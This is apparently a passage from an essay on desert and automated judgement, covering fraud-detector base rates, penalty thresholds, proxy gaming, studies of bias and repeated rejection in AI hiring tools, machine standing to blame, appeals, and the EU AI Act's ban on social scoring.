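The detector flags 590 people, of whom 95 cheated. Only about 16 per cent of those flagged deserve a penalty, although the detector classifies 95 per cent of all claimants correctly. Honest people outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are cheats.

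If 10 per cent of claimants cheated, 68 per cent of the people the same detector flagged would be cheats. So the office can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct unless it knows how common cheating is, and that rate describes the other claimants, not the person it is thinking of penalising.

A second test can help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, nearly four in five people who fail both are cheats. But the mistakes often aren't independent. A claimant whose employer files wage records late will probably fail any test that uses those records.

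### Why penalties need stronger evidence than rewards

The office still has to decide how sure it should be before it penalises anyone. Let p be the probability that a claimant cheated, H the harm of penalising an honest person, and M the harm of letting a cheat go. A penalty does less expected harm than doing nothing only if:

p > H / (H + M)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and about 91 per cent if penalising an honest person is ten times as bad as letting a cheat go. Penalising everyone the detector flags would make sense only if letting a cheat go were more than five times as bad as penalising an honest person, which few people believe.

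A flag can still justify a milder response. Asking 590 people for a payslip in order to find 95 cheats may be reasonable if the office keeps paying all 590 while it checks.

Rewards can require less certainty than penalties. Suppose a town gives $100 to everyone who helped during a flood, but some of the sign-in sheets washed away. If refusing a real helper is twice as bad as paying someone who stayed at home, the town should pay anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of having helped. A 60 per cent chance of having helped is therefore enough to pay a resident, even though a 60 per cent chance of having cheated is not enough to penalise a claimant. The difference shrinks when the fund is fixed, because every undeserved payment leaves less for others.

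Different thresholds may partly explain why most theories give desert a larger role in punishment than in distribution. *Smilansky, Arneson, and the Asymmetry of Desert* (Moriarty, 2013) rejects Smilansky's defence of this difference and suggests that the consequences of using desert in each area explain it better. Moriarty still thinks desert can matter in distribution. The harm from mistakes would support that view, since it is a reason to be careful with penalties but not to ignore people's work when paying them.

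### Learning to look deserving

Proxies also get worse once people know they are being used. If the town announces that it will pay residents $500 for each year their names appear on the flood-defence sign-in sheets, some will sign in and leave without working. The sheets were a decent measure of Ruth's work because she had no reason to falsify them.

Some responses to a published proxy are harmless or even useful. If the hospital pharmacy rewards applicants for passing a pharmacology exam, they will study pharmacology, and its patients will be safer. Problems arise when people can raise their score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

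For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested the recruitment platforms Manatal and Talenteria, which both use AI to score how well a CV matches a job. It submitted CVs written by people and CVs that ChatGPT had generated using the language of the job description. The generated CVs scored higher on both platforms, although they did not name the companies the candidate had worked for or the university she had attended. An applicant who noticed this could get ahead by removing information about herself.

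Keeping the criteria secret would make them harder to game but would also prevent honest applicants from finding mistakes. The practical solution is to choose criteria that are hard to satisfy without doing the thing that matters. A supervised skills test is therefore better than a CV, though it costs more.

### Four million job applications

Employers already use merit scores on a large scale. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. A program then recommended some of them for the job, and the rest were unlikely to hear from a human recruiter.

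For each job, pymetrics trained the program to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The program therefore measured merit by how closely someone's way of playing games matched that of current staff. A close match might be a good sign of ability, but it might also reflect whom the employer happened to hire before.

The researchers checked for racial disparities with a standard from American employment law. Under this standard, a disparity warrants scrutiny when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, so the software met the standard.

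The result changed when the researchers examined each of the 1,746 positions separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. About 11 per cent of the remaining positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5 per cent failed it for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for each of these jobs at the same rate as the most selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

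Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains how an average can hide racial bias. A tool might recommend 80 per cent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 40 per cent for finance jobs, but 60 per cent of white applicants for both. If equal numbers of Black applicants apply for each kind of job, the tool recommends 60 per cent of each group overall, although a Black applicant for a finance job has only two-thirds of a white applicant's chance of being recommended. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to pool the data in this way.

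They also found that the software repeatedly rejected the same people. Of those who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10 per cent for all four. If each application had independently had the average 41.8 per cent chance of rejection, about 3 per cent would have been rejected for all four. The researchers' own comparison, which uses the actual rejection rate for each position, also shows more repeated rejection than chance would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicts.

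Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If an applicant played badly because she had a cold, that result would count in her applications during that time to every employer that used the software. In a few cases, different employers even used the same model.

When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

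*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared program must exclude people in this way. Suppose 90 firms use the same ranking and each hires one of 100 applicants. The first firm takes the top person, the second takes the next, and someone the first firm rejects may still get a job at the fortieth. Ten people end up without a job, the same number as if every firm had its own ranking. This reply works well for employers who choose the best person still available. It fits pymetrics less well, because its models used a fixed cut-off, and applicants who fell below it stayed below it when stronger candidates found work.

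### What the hiring studies leave open

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so we cannot tell from their data whether an applicant was rejected repeatedly because she was unsuited to the jobs or because the models shared a mistake. Ten excellent interviewers would all reject a person who was unsuited to all ten jobs, and their decisions would be correlated too.

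The racial disparities are enough to justify an investigation under American law, but they don't show whether the software mismeasured Black and Asian applicants or accurately measured differences caused by unequal schooling or something else. The true disparities may also be larger, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race.

Privacy International found a different fault when it tested two hiring platforms, which gave different scores to identical CVs. In January and February 2026, it created ten identical listings for a technologist's job and ten for a legal officer's job. For each job, it had ten test candidates with identical CVs apply to one listing each. On Talenteria, the scores varied enough to decide whether a candidate got an interview or a rejection. Both platforms explained little about how they scored CVs.

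This test can reveal a mistake without measuring merit. Two identical candidates are equally qualified for identical jobs, so if their scores differ, at least one score is wrong. But the test used only a few CVs on two platforms, and it doesn't show how often the better of two real applicants loses. A platform could also be consistent and still be wrong, as pymetrics may have been.

Inconsistent scoring is in one way easier on applicants than a consistent error, because someone who is unlucky with one application may be lucky with the next, while a consistent error affects every application they make. We also cannot tell from either study whether the people who got through deserved to, because nobody recorded how hard any applicant had worked for their abilities. Without that record, even software that measured merit perfectly could not show who was deserving.

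### Whether an institution may enforce one view of desert

Better data would not answer the worry that a state is paternalistic if it enforces one view of desert. Some citizens admire hard work above everything, and others think caring for a sick parent deserves more than a career. If a state pays people according to one of these views, it seems to treat those who hold the other as less than equal.

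Kuppler and colleagues note two replies. Some desert bases may be uncontroversial, and a state may reasonably enforce others even if some citizens disagree. They also say that a state has a reason to consider desert, because doing so treats people as responsible for what they do, but they add that there are other ways of respecting people.

If disagreement alone were enough to rule out a principle, the objection would also rule out need and equality, which people dispute too, and the relief fund has to divide its money somehow. Still, a state has good reason to be more cautious about desert. A council can pay Tomas because his house is gone without forming any opinion of him, but to pay Idris less because he bought a boat, it has to judge how he lives.

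The council can meet much of the objection by publishing narrow criteria in advance. One such rule might be that anyone who knowingly lies on the form must repay the money and a further 10 per cent. This does not depend on a general theory of virtue, and people who admire hard work and people who admire care can both accept it. A rule that rewards "good citizens" cannot be defended this way. Ruth's case falls in between. Most residents would probably agree that ten years on the flood defences deserves something, but a single mother with no free evenings might ask why the council counts only that kind of work.

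Automation makes this disagreement more important. Caseworkers have slightly different views of who deserves help, so a claimant may get a sympathetic caseworker. A program applies the same view to everybody. This is an improvement if citizens could accept that view, but otherwise dissenters have no other decision-maker to turn to.

### Whether a machine can blame anyone

Another objection is that blame has to come from someone entitled to give it. Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy thinks about each case and decides the sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows a program that chooses sentences as well as she does. Taylor argues that something is missing from Joe's court, even if every offender gets the same sentence Judy would have given.

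He thinks condemnation is missing. A prison sentence differs from a parking fine partly because it expresses the community's disapproval, and a longer sentence expresses more of it. This matters to victims because it shows that the community takes their rights seriously. Joe is responsible for choosing to rely on the program, but he has not considered why one burglar gets two years and another gets three. The individual sentences are therefore not his own judgements and do not express his disapproval.

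The argument has weak points. The court has already condemned the burglar by convicting him, and sending him to prison condemns him further, so it's unclear what condemnation the choice between a two-year and a three-year sentence must add. Joe also heard the evidence and may disapprove of the burglary as much as Judy does. And a tired judge who feels nothing about a shoplifter still seems able to condemn him on the community's behalf.

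Taylor's answer is more moderate than a ban. He requires "meaningful public control", which means that people with the standing to act for the community must be responsible for each sentence. They do not have to be judges. Officials who design a sentencing program could meet the requirement if they understand what it will do and follow the community's values. The developers of a private program such as COMPAS, whose workings are a trade secret, probably don't meet it, though a company could if a democratic body controlled the design closely enough.

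Other writers locate the problem in the machine itself:

- According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A robot judge can't be, since it cannot experience punishment as a human does.
- The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. A morally responsible agent must be able to recognise other people's claims and answer to them, and algorithms cannot do so.
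- Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge could predict a good judge's decision correctly and still lack the kind of reasons a valid judgement needs, because its prediction would rest on correlations such as patterns of words in legal texts.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte disagree with Véliz's conclusion. They argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy because their behaviour can show the quality of their will. Even if they are right, being able to deserve blame doesn't give a system the authority to blame others, just as being a responsible agent doesn't give a stranger in a courtroom the authority to sentence anyone.

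Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection is weaker when a program applies published criteria. When a program adds 10 per cent to the repayment of anyone an official has found to have lied, its output rests on the reason stated in the rule rather than on a guess from patterns of words. The council that passed the rule can defend that reason. The objection applies much more strongly to a language model trained on old judgements that suggests sentences for offenders.

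Standing matters less when a decision expresses no blame or praise. An orchestra that rejects a violinist isn't condemning her, so it can use a program to score auditions without raising this problem. Praise raises it much as blame does. The relief program could print a letter thanking Ruth for ten years of work, but if nobody at the council knew about the letter, it is hard to see how the town would have thanked her.

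### Explanation, review and appeal

People judged by a program often want to know why, and they also want someone to consider their case. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that the demand for consideration is more basic. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin and openly admits it has fully explained the decision, but still wrongs the defendant by not giving him due consideration.

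On their account, due consideration requires decision-makers to take proper care in finding out the facts about a person and to respond properly to those facts. In many settings, this is a strong reason to avoid programs whose rules nobody can understand, though other reasons can outweigh it. Their example is an imagined program that rates everyone called Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend, whatever the other evidence. The name is so rare that the rule would hardly affect the program's overall accuracy, and an audit of error rates would probably miss it. A court that used the program without knowing the rule couldn't see that it was treating people called Aloysius unfairly.

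Explanations also help people correct mistakes. American lenders who refuse someone credit must tell them which features of their application mattered most, which makes it easier to challenge a wrong record or do better next time. For the benefits office, a useful explanation would be "your employer reported $300 more than you did in March", because the claimant can check that, whereas she couldn't tell from "your risk score is 0.83" what to dispute.

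Review protects honest claimants only as well as officials carry it out. Suppose officials examine all 590 flagged cases, which involve 95 cheats and 495 honest people, and confirm every cheat. If they clear 95 per cent of the honest people, they penalise about 25 of them along with the 95 cheats, so most penalties are deserved. But people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too readily, which is called automation bias. If the officials clear only one honest person in five, they penalise 396 of them, and about four in five penalties are still undeserved.

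Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to prevent this kind of deference in criminal cases. As *Artificial Administration in Action* explains, a COMPAS score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support it. This is better than requiring only the judge's signature, but a judge who has already seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a long sentence. A safer procedure is for the official to record a provisional decision before seeing the score.

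Appeals have a different weakness. The person harmed by the mistake has to do the work of correcting it. If only half of the 495 honest claimants appeal, the others lose money they were owed, even if every appeal succeeds. The office should therefore review a case before imposing a penalty and keep appeals for the mistakes that remain.

### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union has made some judgements of this kind illegal. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI to score people, by companies as well as governments. The ban applies when a system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, and does so on the basis of their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to unfavourable treatment of at least one of two kinds:

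- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from;
- treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

Suppose the town scored residents on five years of library fines and parking tickets, and paid low scorers less after the flood. That would very likely break the first condition. If the town used only benefit records but cut off a claimant for ten years because she once got a date wrong, it would probably break the second.

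According to the Act's preamble, the ban on social scoring should not affect lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose. A bank can still use repayment history to assess a loan, and a benefits office can check claims against earnings, as long as the consequences are justified and proportionate. A test for one job is hardly a social score, although Bommasani and colleagues think hiring systems like the one they studied probably count as "high-risk" under other parts of the Act. The EU has since postponed the duties that apply to those systems.

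Like limiting retributivism, the second condition sets only an upper limit. It never requires an institution to be as harsh as someone deserves or to reward anyone. It also shares the difficulty of setting amounts, since the Act does not define how serious a given behaviour is or what response would match it.

A score can be proportionate and still be unlawful. Under the first condition, a library could not refuse to lend books to a man because he had cheated on his taxes, even if losing his library card would be a mild punishment for tax fraud. He may deserve the punishment, but it isn't the library's place to impose it. The ban therefore includes something like a requirement of standing, as well as a limit on severity.

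Errors make the second condition stricter than it first appears. If the benefits office fined all 590 people the detector flagged, it would fine 495 who had done nothing wrong, and any fine would be disproportionate to their conduct. The courts must decide how much evidence the Act requires to justify a penalty.

It is unclear how the ban would apply to the flood fund. Reducing Idris's payment because he ignored insurance warnings may not count as scoring, since it uses only one decision, from a closely related context. Paying Ruth extra benefits her, but because the fund is fixed, it leaves less for Tomas, who has done nothing wrong and has no free time to volunteer. It is uncertain whether that would count as unfavourable treatment of him.

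### Whether human judges do better

Defenders of automated judgement reply that people are also bad at judging desert. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that well-designed automated sentencing would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and finds the usual worries about transparency, privacy and bias unpersuasive or inapplicable. Sentences for similar crimes already differ from judge to judge. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* points out that a judge's brain is "also a black box", because judges give reasons only for the factors they consciously considered.

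This is a strong reply to the measurement objection. Caseworkers use proxies too, such as a nervous manner or a story that sounds rehearsed, and nobody publishes their error rates. If a program makes fewer and less harmful mistakes than the people it replaces, refusing to use it means more honest claimants lose their money. But someone has to show this for each use, which is hard when nobody knows who deserved what. Anyone who appeals to "well-designed" systems assumes the designers have already solved that problem.

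An average error rate also hides differences between human errors and a program's. Fifty caseworkers will mostly make different mistakes, and a claimant can ask for another caseworker. A program with the same error rate may be wrong about the same people every time, as the pymetrics data suggest. However, an engineer who finds the rule about Aloysius can delete it for everyone in an afternoon, which no training course can do for the errors of fifty caseworkers.

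Accuracy is a weaker reply to the objection that machines lack the standing to judge desert. A neighbour who correctly works out that a burglar deserves two years still has no right to lock him in her cellar. Unlike the neighbour, human judges hold an office that the community created and can take away. A program could operate under such an office if the people who hold the office remain responsible for what the program does.

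The benefits office could use its detector this way. It would pay the 9,410 unflagged claims automatically, including five from cheats, without anyone having to judge those claimants. For each of the other 590, a named official would read the file, hear the claimant's explanation and decide. If each hearing takes an hour, one person would need about four months to do them all, and the town would have to pay for that work largely to protect people who did nothing wrong.
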